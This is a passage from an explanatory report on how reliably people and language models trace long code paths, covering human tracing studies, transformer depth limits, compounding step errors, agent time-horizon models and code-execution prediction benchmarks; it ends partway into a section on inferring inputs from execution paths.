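# How well language models follow long, intricate code paths, and what that means for automating programming

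## What it means to follow a code path, and how well people do it

A computer program is a list of instructions, and its input determines which of them the computer carries out, in what order and how many times. A code path is the sequence of instructions carried out for one particular input. Programmers follow code paths by reading the code, which they call tracing, when they need to know why a program gave a wrong answer or what a proposed change would break. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can also read and write code. How much of programming they could take over depends partly on whether they can carry out long procedures as reliably as the best human programmer, above all tracing a program through many steps and branches.

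A program starts with x = 7 and repeats one rule five times: if x is even, halve it; otherwise, triple it and add one. The program state is the value of every variable at a given moment, which here is just the current x. An execution trace records each line the computer executes and the program state after it. *Developers Ask Reachability Questions* (LaToza and Myers, 2010) formally defines a trace as a list of pairs ⟨s, env⟩, where s is a statement and env gives every variable in s a value. In the example, x takes the values 7, 22, 11, 34, 17 and 52. The table compares these with the values someone would get by making one mistake, treating 22 as odd in the second pass.

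| Pass | Correct branch | x | Branch with one slip | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | 7 | | 7 |
| 1 | triple, add one | 22 | triple, add one | 22 |
| 2 | halve | 11 | triple, add one (wrong) | 67 |
| 3 | triple, add one | 34 | triple, add one | 202 |
| 4 | halve | 17 | halve | 101 |
| 5 | triple, add one | 52 | triple, add one | 304 |

After the slip, this person does the arithmetic in passes 3 to 5 correctly and chooses the right branch for each value they have, but every value from pass 2 onwards is wrong. Such an error can also go unnoticed. Both 52 and 304 are even, so if the program printed only whether the final x is even, the faulty trace would still give the right answer. A correct output is therefore weaker evidence of correct tracing than correct program states along the way, and some tests of models measure both. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction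 in Real Programs* (2026), the strongest model setting predicted 93.0% of final outputs correctly on shorter inputs but stayed below 66% on both tasks that required predicting program states.

### Models, agents and plans

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with each token depending on the text before it. The context window is the text the model can take into account at once, including its own earlier output. Given the program above, a model may answer "52" straight away, or it may first write out 22, 11, 34 and 17. These intermediate steps are called a chain of thought. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward.

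An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a terminal where it can execute programs, until it stops or is stopped. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools and controls what stays in the context window and when the loop continues. An agent's score therefore measures the model and harness together, and the same model can score higher or lower in a different harness.

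It also helps to distinguish planning (deciding which steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). In the x = 7 example, the program is the plan, so only execution is left. Someone looking for a bug in a large program has to do both, because nobody has told them which path to follow.

### What "as well as the best human" could mean

The phrase has at least three readings, and evidence for one of them can be nearly worthless for another.

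Following a code path can mean three things. The first is unaided tracing, where a person reads the code and keeps the program state in their head. The nearest equivalent for a model is answering at once, without a chain of thought. The parallel is loose, because a model that answers at once still has the whole program in its context window, whereas people in some of the experiments below could see only one line at a time. The second is tracing with written notes, where the person has pencil and paper and the model has its chain of thought. *ReMind* (2025) gives a definition that covers both kinds of tracing, in which the model receives a program and an input and must predict the output by reasoning alone, without running the code. The third meaning is closest to a programmer's job. The task is long, and the person or agent may use tests, a debugger (a tool that pauses a running program and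 shows the values of its variables) and any other tool that executes the code.

*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways for a model to solve 40 algorithmic tasks. Writing a program for the computer to execute scored 31.6 percentage points higher than reasoning in words. When the model wrote the program but had to simulate it in its own text, the advantage over reasoning in words was only 0.15 points. So on these tasks the gain came from the computer's reliable execution, and putting the reasoning into code contributed almost nothing. A high score with tools is therefore weak evidence of how well the same model traces code itself.

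Tests of output prediction bear on unaided tracing when the model answers at once, and on tracing with notes when it writes a chain of thought. The theory of how errors build up over many steps, experiments that train models on execution traces, and tests of long procedures that give the model the plan also bear on these two readings. Benchmarks of long programming jobs, searches for faults in real code, and companies' records of their own agents bear on the third reading, because the agents can usually run the code they write. This last group includes measurements of time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

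### How far people get in their heads

*The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing* (Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan, 2021) provides the most direct measurements of unaided tracing. Its participants were recruited online, had to pass a short Python test, and were told not to write anything down. In one experiment, 15 participants saw ten pairs such as "x = 4" for two seconds each, then tried to recall the value of every variable. They recalled 6.5 values on average when the names were single letters and 7.2 when the names were nouns, a difference that was not statistically significant. Scores varied widely, with five participants averaging nine or better in both conditions.

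A second experiment came closer to real tracing. Participants worked through an 11-line program one line at a time, without being able to look back. Each line set a new variable to the sum or difference of earlier ones. The trial ended at the first wrong answer, on average near line 8. Of the 101 errors, 53 were what Crichton and colleagues call substitutions, answers that would have been right if the values of two variables were swapped. For example, if a = 3 and b = 8, a participant might answer 9 for a + 1. The other 48 were calculation errors. Substitutions tended to come later, at a median of line 7.0, compared with 3.5 for calculation errors, which fits the idea that memory fills up. Some of that gap could come from how the errors were classified, though, because a random wrong number is more likely to match some swap when there are more variables.

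These figures give a rough estimate of step accuracy, the probability of carrying out a single step of a procedure correctly. Fourteen people did ten trials each and must have answered roughly 1,070 lines in total. They made 101 errors, so their accuracy was about 90% per line. At this rate, few people would get through a path of fifty lines without an error. The theoretical measure of this limit is horizon length, the number of steps completed without error at a stated success rate.

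When participants could view the whole program, but with every line blurred except the one under the mouse pointer, they split almost evenly between two strategies. Some started at the top and worked down. Others started from the last line and went back for each value as they needed it. On straight-line code, this second group revisited lines more often, which Crichton and colleagues interpreted largely as a sign of forgetting. None of the programs in the four experiments had a loop, an if-statement or a variable that changed value, so the experiments didn't cover even the x = 7 program, which has a branch and overwrites x.

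*Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* (Peitek, Mucke and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment using short Java programs with loops and branches. The 37 participants, 27 of them students, read up to 32 snippets within an hour. They studied each snippet until they felt they understood it, then saw an input, worked out the output mentally and chose among four answers. They got 74% right overall. All 35 who saw a palindrome checker answered correctly, but only 5 of 36 did so for the Ackermann function, which calls itself on the result of another call to itself. That is below the 25% expected from blind guessing, though participants could also skip a question.

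An older online experiment found similar results. In *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?* (2013), Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine asked 162 people to type the exact output of ten Python programs of 3 to 24 lines. Of the 1,602 answers, 1,007 matched exactly, and some of the others differed only in formatting. More than half of the participants had a year or less of Python experience.

Scores are worse in a study that allowed pencil and paper, even though these should remove the memory limit. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) gave 50 computer science undergraduates scratch paper, 75 minutes and 12 questions each. The students got about 40% right on the original functions, which had fewer than 15 lines, and 31% on versions with both names and control flow scrambled. The questions used Python and JavaScript, but 14 students reported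 no experience with Python and 16 reported none with JavaScript, so the 40% doesn't show how well a good programmer would do with notes.

In one question from that study, students had to give the value of a recursive function (one that calls itself) for the input 14. The function computes a series in which each term is the sum of the three before it, and the correct answer is 927. A literal trace goes through more than 3,000 calls, but someone who sees what the function is doing can write the series forwards on paper (0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 4, 7 and so on) and reach the answer in twelve short sums. Of twelve answers on versions that left the control flow unchanged, one was right. Most of the wrong ones were numbers near the input, such as 12 or 15, or small Fibonacci numbers, so it looks as if many students never started on the sums. They probably lacked a plan for using the paper, since the arithmetic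 is easy.

### How experts get out of tracing

Experts trace less than one might expect because they recognise several lines as one familiar unit, a habit psychologists call chunking. A programmer who sees that a loop sorts a list can write down the sorted list without following the swaps. *Refactoring for Novices in Java* (2026) describes earlier work in which experts used familiar features, called "beacons", to find the important parts of a program, while novices paid much the same attention to every part. Crichton and colleagues, drawing on older studies, say that experts trace code when it fits no pattern they know.

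Eye-tracking results support part of this. In the experiment by Peitek and colleagues, participants who solved more tasks per minute went back to the same token less often (a correlation of −0.37) and looked at fewer parts of the code (−0.35). Performance correlated only weakly with years of programming (0.15), but more strongly with how participants rated themselves against their peers (0.59). There is weaker support for the claim that experts read code in a less linear order than novices. *From Tokens to Structure* (2026) calls this a consistent finding, but Peitek and colleagues report that when they repeated one of the main studies, reading order depended mostly on the code's execution order.

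Skipping can lead to mistakes. One program Hansen and colleagues used filters two lists and then prints the numbers that the *original* lists have in common. In 22% of answers, the last line gave the numbers common to the filtered lists instead, and participants with more Python experience were more likely to make this mistake. One participant explained afterwards that comparing the filtered lists had seemed like the logical next step.

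With real software, professionals also run the program. LaToza and Myers watched 13 developers make changes to jEdit, a text editor with about 55,000 lines, whose code they did not know. The developers spent 46% of their time reading code and following calls through it, and 22% testing or using the debugger. Most switched quickly between the two. Half of their changes contained a bug. LaToza and Myers could link eight of these bugs to a wrong belief or an open question about which statements the program can reach from a given point.

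LaToza and Myers then observed 17 Microsoft developers at their ordinary work, where nine of the ten longest stretches of debugging or investigation involved trying to answer a question of that sort. One developer took 66 minutes to find the cause of an error message. He searched for its text, read through calls, stepped through the code in the debugger and discovered that a misconfigured project had been giving him false results. He had to find out which of many possible paths mattered. Remembering the values of variables was hardly his problem, because the debugger kept track of the program state. In a survey of 460 Microsoft developers, also by LaToza and Myers, those with more years in the profession did not find such questions easier to answer.

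### The missing measurement of the best

None of these studies measures the very best programmers, and researchers have rarely tried to. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich et al., 2022) reviewed 95 studies from 1979 to 2019. Just over half used only students, nine used only professionals, and the median study had 34 participants. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) compares beginners, intermediates and experts with models on the same items, but its "experts" are the top tier of an ordinary sample.

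*Expert Programmers Have Fine-Tuned Cortical Representations of Source Code* (Ikutani, Kubo and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to studying an elite group. The researchers recruited ten experts by their ratings on AtCoder, a programming contest site, and the group's average rating was in the top 6.5% of registered players. The experts lay in a brain scanner and had ten seconds to look at each program before saying what type of algorithm it was. Higher-rated programmers did this better, which fits the view that expertise is largely recognition, but nobody in the experiment traced code. A search found no studies that scored programmers of this standard on tracing, though some may exist.

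So a model that scores above 74% on short Java snippets has beaten a group of mostly students working in their heads. We can only guess how much better than those students a top contest programmer would do with paper and an hour to spare. That gap matters less when tools are available, because a programmer with a debugger leaves the tracing to the computer. The comparison with an agent then depends on which parts of the program each chooses to run, what each concludes from the result, and whether the finished work is correct.

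## What theory says about long procedures

A language model that traces a program in its own text, without a debugger, has to get every step right. Complexity theory shows that there are limits to what the model's network can compute, regardless of training. Basic probability shows how fast small error rates compound over a long path.

### A fixed number of layers per token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks built as a stack of layers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, and every layer updates all of these lists. Within a layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each list, and a small network then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model picks the next token. Each new token takes one pass through the same number of layers, whether the model is asked to add 2 + 2 or to work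 out what a 300-line program prints.

A longer prompt gives each layer more positions to work on, but it doesn't add layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as computation getting wider and never deeper. Each layer can use only the results of the layers below it, so a pass through 40 layers allows roughly 40 rounds of operations in which each round depends on the last. Such a pass can't follow a program with 1,000 dependent steps one step at a time, so it needs some kind of shortcut.

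Designers accepted this limit for the sake of speed. Because a transformer handles all positions of a training text at once, developers can spread the work over many processors. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that whatever a transformer computes in one pass lies in a class of problems called TC⁰, assuming that the number of bits it uses for each value grows only with the logarithm of the input length. A problem belongs to TC⁰ if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it for inputs of every length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in that length. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority (which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1), and each gate can read any number of inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal expect similar limits for any architecture parallel enough to train at massive scale.

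### Adding numbers and swapping variables

A network of fixed depth can easily carry out some long procedures. If every line of a program adds a number to one variable, the order of the lines doesn't affect the final value. A network can therefore read all the lines at once and count how often each number occurs, which majority gates do well. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on a version in which the total wraps around after 6, as the days of the week do. Networks with few layers did well on inputs of moderate length without writing out any intermediate sums, although they had seen those sums as labels during training.

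Now suppose the program has five variables and every line swaps the values of two of them. Counting the swaps is no longer enough, because their order matters. If a, b and c start as 1, 2 and 3, swapping a with b and then b with c gives 2, 3 and 1, while doing the same swaps in the other order gives 3, 1 and 2. Finding the final values requires composing a long series of permutations (rearrangements) of five objects, and most complexity theorists believe that no circuit of fixed depth can do this for series of every length.

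Their reason is a theorem that David Barrington proved in 1986. It concerns NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve if their depth grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Barrington showed how a fixed-depth circuit can turn any problem in NC¹ into a series of permutations of five objects. If a fixed-depth circuit could also compose that series, TC⁰ would contain every problem in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same. Theorists doubt that they are, but nobody has ruled it out, so this particular limit on transformers rests on a conjecture. The difficulty starts at five objects, because suitable fixed-depth circuits exist for four or fewer.

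The depth needed grows slowly with the number of swaps, though. Neighbouring swaps can be combined in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, so 1,024 swaps take only ten rounds. A single pass could handle quite a long series if the network had learned this method. If the conjecture holds, any real model must fail at some length because it has a fixed number of layers, but the theorems don't establish what that length is.

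He and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to compute the product of a sequence of permutations drawn from a set of 60 (the rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce). On inputs of up to 128 permutations, networks with two layers tracked about the first 8, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. The reach nearly quadrupled each time the depth doubled. During training, the networks received the correct running product at every position, so a lack of feedback doesn't explain the limit. General-purpose models have many more layers, but developers don't train them for this one task, and the experiment gives no reason to think they use their layers as well.

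### What written steps add

When a model writes a token, that token becomes part of the input to the next pass. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth of the result to zero, since the next pass can use all its layers to build on it. The network's depth limits how many dependent operations a model can carry out without writing steps, but with T written tokens it can carry out about T of them.

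In their proof, the model simulates an arbitrary circuit with T gates by writing the output of one gate per token. At each token, attention fetches the two values the next gate needs, and the rest of the layer computes the gate. The same method works for the five-variable program. If the model writes all five values after every line, producing an execution trace, each new row depends only on the previous row and one line of code. This turns a problem that probably has no fixed-depth solution into a series of trivial ones.

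*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the gain depends on the length of the chain. In the table, n is the input length.

| Length of the chain of thought | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| none | at most TC⁰ |
| grows with log n | at most what a computer can solve with memory that grows with log n |
| proportional to n | at least anything that a machine with a fixed, finite number of states can do |
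| polynomial in n | exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proof for the last two rows shows that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, at one token per machine step. A model can't overwrite text it has already produced, so each token records only what changed at that step, and the network reads a memory cell by looking up the latest token that recorded a change to it. This is much like finding a variable's current value in a written list of assignments.

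A very short chain of thought adds almost nothing to what a model can compute. With log n binary tokens there are only about n possible chains, so a fixed-depth circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the consistent one. In general, the chain has to grow with the work, which for a program means roughly one written step for every step on the code path. A loop that runs a million times needs a million written steps, unless the model finds a shortcut like the one for the recursive function described earlier. Merrill and Sabharwal think that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably intractable in practice. An agent that executes the program does not need a model pass for every step.

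Li and colleagues found that written intermediate results helped because the network could read them back, rather than because they gave it more information during training. They trained some networks to predict the same intermediate results without being able to read them back. On permutations of five objects, these networks mostly stayed near 20%, the accuracy expected from guessing a number from 1 to 5, while networks that wrote a chain solved the task. A study by He and colleagues found something similar by removing the chain after training. Its four-layer networks got every length up to 128 right with a chain, but fell to between 1.5% and 1.9% when filler, random tokens or a template replaced it. Guessing among 60 permutations would give 1.7%.

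### What the theorems leave open

A transformer can express a computation if some setting of its internal numbers would carry it out. Training may not find that setting, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge about their own results. Their constructions also use an idealised form of attention and a slightly unusual way of normalising values between layers, and Li and colleagues allow a different network for every input length. The upper limits apply to training too, because a transformer of fixed depth can't learn a computation it can't express.

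He et al. report two cases where training failed to find a solution that exists. One used a different set of 60 elements, for which a fixed-depth circuit can compute the product of any sequence. Networks without a chain still got only a quarter of the long inputs right. In the other case, networks had to write only some of the running products, such as every second or every fourth, and all the networks stayed at chance. Insufficient depth can't be the explanation, since four-layer networks trained with the running product at every position could track about 30 permutations in one pass.

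A model can also learn a procedure and carry it out unreliably. In a test by He and colleagues, Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model from 2025, was given the 60-permutation problem in words. The prompt named 60 orientations of an object and listed where each rotation leads from each orientation, so each step takes one look-up. With its full chain of thought, the model got 62% of the problems right with four rotations and 29% with eight. If errors are independent, that is 89% and 86% accuracy per step. These figures are close to the 90% per line estimated earlier for people tracing code in their heads, although the tasks are too different for a real comparison. The theorems don't rule out solving these problems reliably, because the model could write down every intermediate orientation.

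Without a chain of thought, Qwen3-32B and its smaller relatives scored 3% at best, even with only four rotations. This is weak evidence for the theory, though He and colleagues take it as agreement. The models did just as badly on a set of elements that behaves like plain addition, which one pass can handle in principle. A two-layer network trained for the task can also easily handle four steps. These models probably just hadn't learned to do such look-ups without writing out the steps.

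### How errors multiply

Suppose a model carries out each step correctly with probability p, its step accuracy. It gets through two steps with probability p × p, and through t steps with probability p^t. This assumes that p stays the same throughout, that errors are independent of one another, and that nobody repairs an error once it has happened. To find the number of steps H at which the success rate has fallen to some chosen value s, set p^H = s and take logarithms. This gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), and so

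H = ln(s) / ln(p).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula for horizon length. It gives the following numbers of steps.

| Step accuracy p | 50% success | 80% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | about 6,930 | about 2,230 | about 100 |

Each additional nine in per-step accuracy, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, makes the horizon (the number of steps a model can complete at a required success rate) about ten times as long. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 99% has an even larger effect, dividing the horizon by 69. A model that gets 999 steps in 1,000 right has an even chance of finishing a path of 693 steps, but a 99% chance only if the path is no longer than ten steps.

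The value of p depends on how much work we choose to count as one step. If tracing one line of code takes 20 tokens, and any wrong token spoils the line, then 99% accuracy per line requires about 99.95% accuracy per token.

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that errors compound in autoregressive models, which generate text one token after another. If every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun concluded that fixing this would take a major redesign.

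Sinha and colleagues cite LeCun for the assumptions but draw almost the opposite lesson from them. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% extends the horizon, the number of steps a model can complete with 50% success, from 69 to 693. The same improvement barely changes scores on a benchmark of short questions, so progress may appear to have stalled. They also calculate the step accuracy a model would need for its horizon to keep doubling. Horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps require step accuracies of 50%, 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. The gains in step accuracy shrink from 21 points to 2 while the horizon grows exponentially.

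Both conclusions follow from the formula and don't really contradict each other. LeCun is right that with any fixed error rate above zero, a long enough answer will almost certainly go wrong. The same is true of a person working by hand. For programming, e has to be small enough for the lengths that come up in real work, and only measurement can show whether it is. His argument also depends on every wrong token being fatal, which is the least plausible of the assumptions.

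### When the assumptions fail

If accuracy changes from step to step, the probability of success is the product of the individual step accuracies instead of p^t. If the error rate starts at 1% and climbs steadily to 2% by step 69, the horizon at 50% success is about 50 steps, compared with 69 at a constant 1%. Sinha and colleagues found a similar effect in some models, which make more errors once their own errors are in the context window (self-conditioning). For these models, step accuracy measured on the first few steps would overstate accuracy on later ones.

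Errors that aren't independent can push the other way. Imagine that half of all programs contain nothing that confuses the model, and that in the other half it gets 98% of steps right. Its average step accuracy is 99%, as before. After 69 steps, however, it has succeeded on 62% of the programs instead of 50%, and after 693 steps it is still succeeding on half of them, where the formula predicts 0.1%. The average hides the fact that the failures are concentrated in particular programs. (Concentrated errors also limit what a model can gain from repeating a step and taking a majority vote.)

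Repair changes the numbers most. Suppose the model, or some check around it, catches 90% of errors and puts them right before they do any damage. With p = 0.99, one step in 100 goes wrong, but only one in 1,000 stays wrong. The effective step accuracy is

1 − (0.01 × 0.1) = 0.999,

and the horizon at 50% success rises from 69 steps to 693. Catching nine errors in ten is worth as much as making a tenth as many.

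This calculation leaves out false alarms. If a check catches 90% of errors but also spoils 1% of correct steps, the total error rate is about 1.09%, which is worse than the 1% rate without a check. If it spoils only 0.1% of correct steps, the horizon is about 348 steps, half the length given by the simple calculation. So a model that checks its own work has to leave correct steps alone nearly all the time. The errors that a check misses may also be of one particular kind, and then running the same check again won't help.

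Theory gives some reason for optimism about checking a trace that is written out in full. He et al. point out that when each row follows directly from the previous row and one element of the input, a single pass can check all the rows in parallel, even though the model had to produce them one after another. This advantage disappears if the trace skips steps, because the checker then has to redo the missing ones. If the checker has only the final answer, checking is as hard as solving the problem.

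Agents usually check their work differently, by running the program and seeing whether the tests pass. This catches an error only if it changes a result that the tests cover, and the slip in the x = 7 example might not. The 90% is therefore an illustration, and the true figure will depend on the tests as much as on the model.

### Ord's half-life for agents

Real programming work rarely divides into countable steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measures a task's length by the time a skilled human would need, as time horizons do. He proposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of that human time, however far into the task it has got. In survival analysis, the study of how long things last before they fail, this is called a constant hazard rate. Radioactive atoms also have one, which is why Ord describes agents as having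 a half-life.

If the failure rate per minute is λ, the probability of completing a task that takes a human T minutes is e^(−λT). This is p^t again, with minutes in place of steps. The time horizon at success rate q is the T for which e^(−λT) = q, which is −ln(q)/λ. Dividing the horizon at 80% by the horizon at 50% makes λ cancel out:

T₈₀ / T₅₀ = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.322.

So the model predicts that every agent, good or bad, has an 80% horizon about a third as long as its 50% horizon. This is roughly because an agent with an 80% chance of completing each task has about a 50% chance of completing three in a row (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would reach 80% on tasks of a little over three hours and 99% on tasks of about nine minutes.

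Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work correctly therefore has only a 25% chance of finishing two days' work correctly.

Ord fitted his curve to results from METR, a research organisation that measures time horizons, and found that it matched about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter. (METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet give a ratio of 0.25.) He takes the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents aren't good at recovering from mistakes. The fit is weaker evidence for the claim about recovery, because an agent that repairs a fixed 90% of its errors also fails at a constant rate, just a lower one, so its curve has the same shape and the same ratio of 0.322.

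Human results fitted less well. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which would imply about 6% at twelve hours, but they completed more than 20% of tasks of that length. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also notes that the data mix people of different ability, which makes the success rate decline more slowly even if each person fails at a constant rate.

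In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant failure rate. An analysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull curve, in which a parameter k allows the failure rate to change. The rate is constant at k = 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The analysis estimated k at around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans. With k = 0.6, the predicted ratio of the 80% to the 50% horizon drops from 0.322 to 0.15, and the agent with a ten-hour horizon would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about half a minute. METR's own type of curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and predicts a 99% horizon some twenty times as long. Ord calls horizons at this level of reliability "deeply uncertain".

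Such a falling curve may also come from the mix of tasks, as Ord had warned in a footnote to the earlier paper. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half of the tasks and one hour on the rest. Its failure rate is constant within each task, but over the whole set its 80% horizon is 0.64 hours and its 50% horizon is 2.6 hours, a ratio of about 0.245. Someone who saw only the overall curve might wrongly conclude that the agent becomes more reliable the longer it works.

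Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this ambiguity is general. When the curve METR fits has a ratio of a quarter or less, it is compatible with either a constant or a rising failure rate within each task. More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two, but running an agent twice on the same task can help. If the rate is constant, the chance that both runs succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. The equivalent single task is more than twice as long if the rate falls within tasks, and less than twice as long if it rises.

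Zhao applies this to METR's repeated runs and finds no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. The data point to a rising rate for the five most capable models in METR's older release. In the newer release, the evidence for a rising rate disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that humans were timed on. These results all depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm, above all that separate runs are independent. Even if the rate does rise, the cause could be that errors compound as the agent works, or that tasks that take people longer are disproportionately harder for agents from the start. To distinguish these, researchers would have to run agents repeatedly on the same task cut to several lengths, and METR's data contain no task at more than one length.

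## Tests that ask models to predict what a program will do

To test how reliably models trace code, researchers give a model a program and an input, switch off its tools so it can't run the program, and compare its answer with the result of running it. They may ask for the output, the program's state at some point during the run, or the lines that run. In a harder version, they give the model a code path and ask for an input that makes the program follow it.

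*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* includes a contest program that reads a string of zeros and ones. Its main loop, with shorter variable names and a simpler layout, is:

```
a = b = total = 0
for each character c in the string:
    if c is "0":   a, b = 1, a + b
    otherwise:     a, b = b, a + 1
    total = total + b
print total
```

On each line with two assignments, both new values use the old a and b. For the string 00110 the trace is short.

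| Character | a | b | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The program prints 9. A second question uses the same program with "01" repeated 501 times as input, so the loop runs 1,002 times and the program prints 251,502. Two more questions use this long input but ask for the values of several variables, one halfway through the loop and the other just after it ends.

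A model can answer the second question without tracing all 1,002 passes. After m repetitions of "01", the total is always m × (m + 1), so after 501 repetitions it is 501 × 502 = 251,502. A model that works through the first few passes may notice this pattern and finish with one multiplication. A correct answer on a long path may therefore come from tracing or from a shortcut, and the score is the same either way.

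### The first tests and how quickly scores rose

CRUXEval, which Gu, Rozière and colleagues released in 2024, set the pattern for these tests. It has 800 generated Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, short enough for a good programmer to work through in about a minute. The model is given an input and predicts the output, or is given an output and predicts an input that would produce it. GPT-4 got the best result at the time, 81% on outputs, when it wrote a chain of thought. Models had more trouble with longer traces in two other early tests. In Code Simulation Challenges (2024), La Malfa and colleagues treated models as if they were processors and found them fragile on repeated operations. CoCoNUT (Beger and Dutta, 2025) asked for the sequence of executed lines, and the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, got the whole sequence right for 47% of the tasks in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises.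 Later models leave little room for improvement on CRUXEval. *The Path Not Taken* (2026) reports that Grok-4 in reasoning mode scored between 86% and 97% on CRUXEval items, depending on the direction of the question and the number of attempts. On PythonSaga, the most complex of the paper's three sets of programs, its scores ranged from 55% to 96%.

### Longer runs and the values along the way

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (October 2026) reports tests of four recent models on 400 sets of four questions like those above, built mostly from contest programs in Python and C++. Each request could take up to an hour with reasoning on and half an hour with it off. The providers' token limits are unknown, so some wrong answers may come from a model running out of tokens. The table gives the percentage of completed answers that were correct.

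| Model | Reasoning | Output, short input | Output, long input | State inside loop | State after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | on | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | minimal | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | on | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | on | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | on | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
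| Qwen3.8-27B | off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Without reasoning, the models almost never gave a correct program state. This would be expected if a single pass through the network can't carry out many dependent steps, although a state question also requires several values to be right at once. Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning scored about the same on short and long inputs, so it probably wasn't tracing the code in either case. Its correct answers may have come from guessing or from easy items.

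With reasoning on, GPT-5.6 Sol got 77.0% of outputs right on the long inputs but only 63.5% of the states after the loop. In the item above, the state after the loop includes the total that the program prints, so anyone who knows the state also knows the output. For some programs, then, the model probably found the output without finding the other values. Part of the gap could come from the question format, because the state questions add an instruction to the program and require a structured answer. *CoRE* (2026) addresses this problem with a score that measures whether correct outputs are backed by consistent intermediate values across different programs that do the same job.

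Models make more wrong predictions when a program's input is longer. Across the four settings with reasoning on, there were 1,372 pairs of answers, each covering the short and long inputs to the same Python program. Only the short-input answer was correct in 339 pairs, and only the long-input answer was correct in 26. Longer inputs often also involve larger numbers and different branches, so length may not be the only cause.

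Path length predicted errors only weakly when the researchers compared different programs with each other. They analysed 8,721 answers on Python programs, adjusting for the model, the type of question and the amount of data the program held. Doubling the number of executed instructions raised the odds of an error by about 5%, and the data are also compatible with no effect. Under the p^t formula, doubling the path would reduce a success rate of 75% to 56%, more than doubling the odds of an error. So some programs that run for only a few steps are hard for models, while others that run for thousands are easy. Shortcuts like m × (m + 1) are a likely reason, but the scores alone can't confirm it.

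The researchers asked 120 questions about one routine in NetworkX, a widely used Python package for working with networks. GPT-5.6 Sol answered six correctly, all of them about outputs, and no other setting produced a correct answer. Neither this routine nor the contest programs that make up most of the benchmark can represent library code in general.

In a small side experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol received a checked hint about each of 12 difficult programs, such as a recurrence that the loop obeys. With the hints, its score rose from 24 to 26 out of 36 when it gave only the answer, and stayed at 24 when it also had to explain itself. Twelve programs are too few to show whether such hints help.

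### Working back from a path to an input

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?*, tested the reverse task. They ran solutions to LeetCode programming problems on example inputs, recorded each executed statement, and asked 14 models for an input that would make the program follow the same path. They also gave the models the direction of each branch and a counter for every loop. The 509 paths averaged 233 statements, 103 of them branches or loop tests. A correct answer had to reproduce the path exactly when run, but it could differ from the original input.

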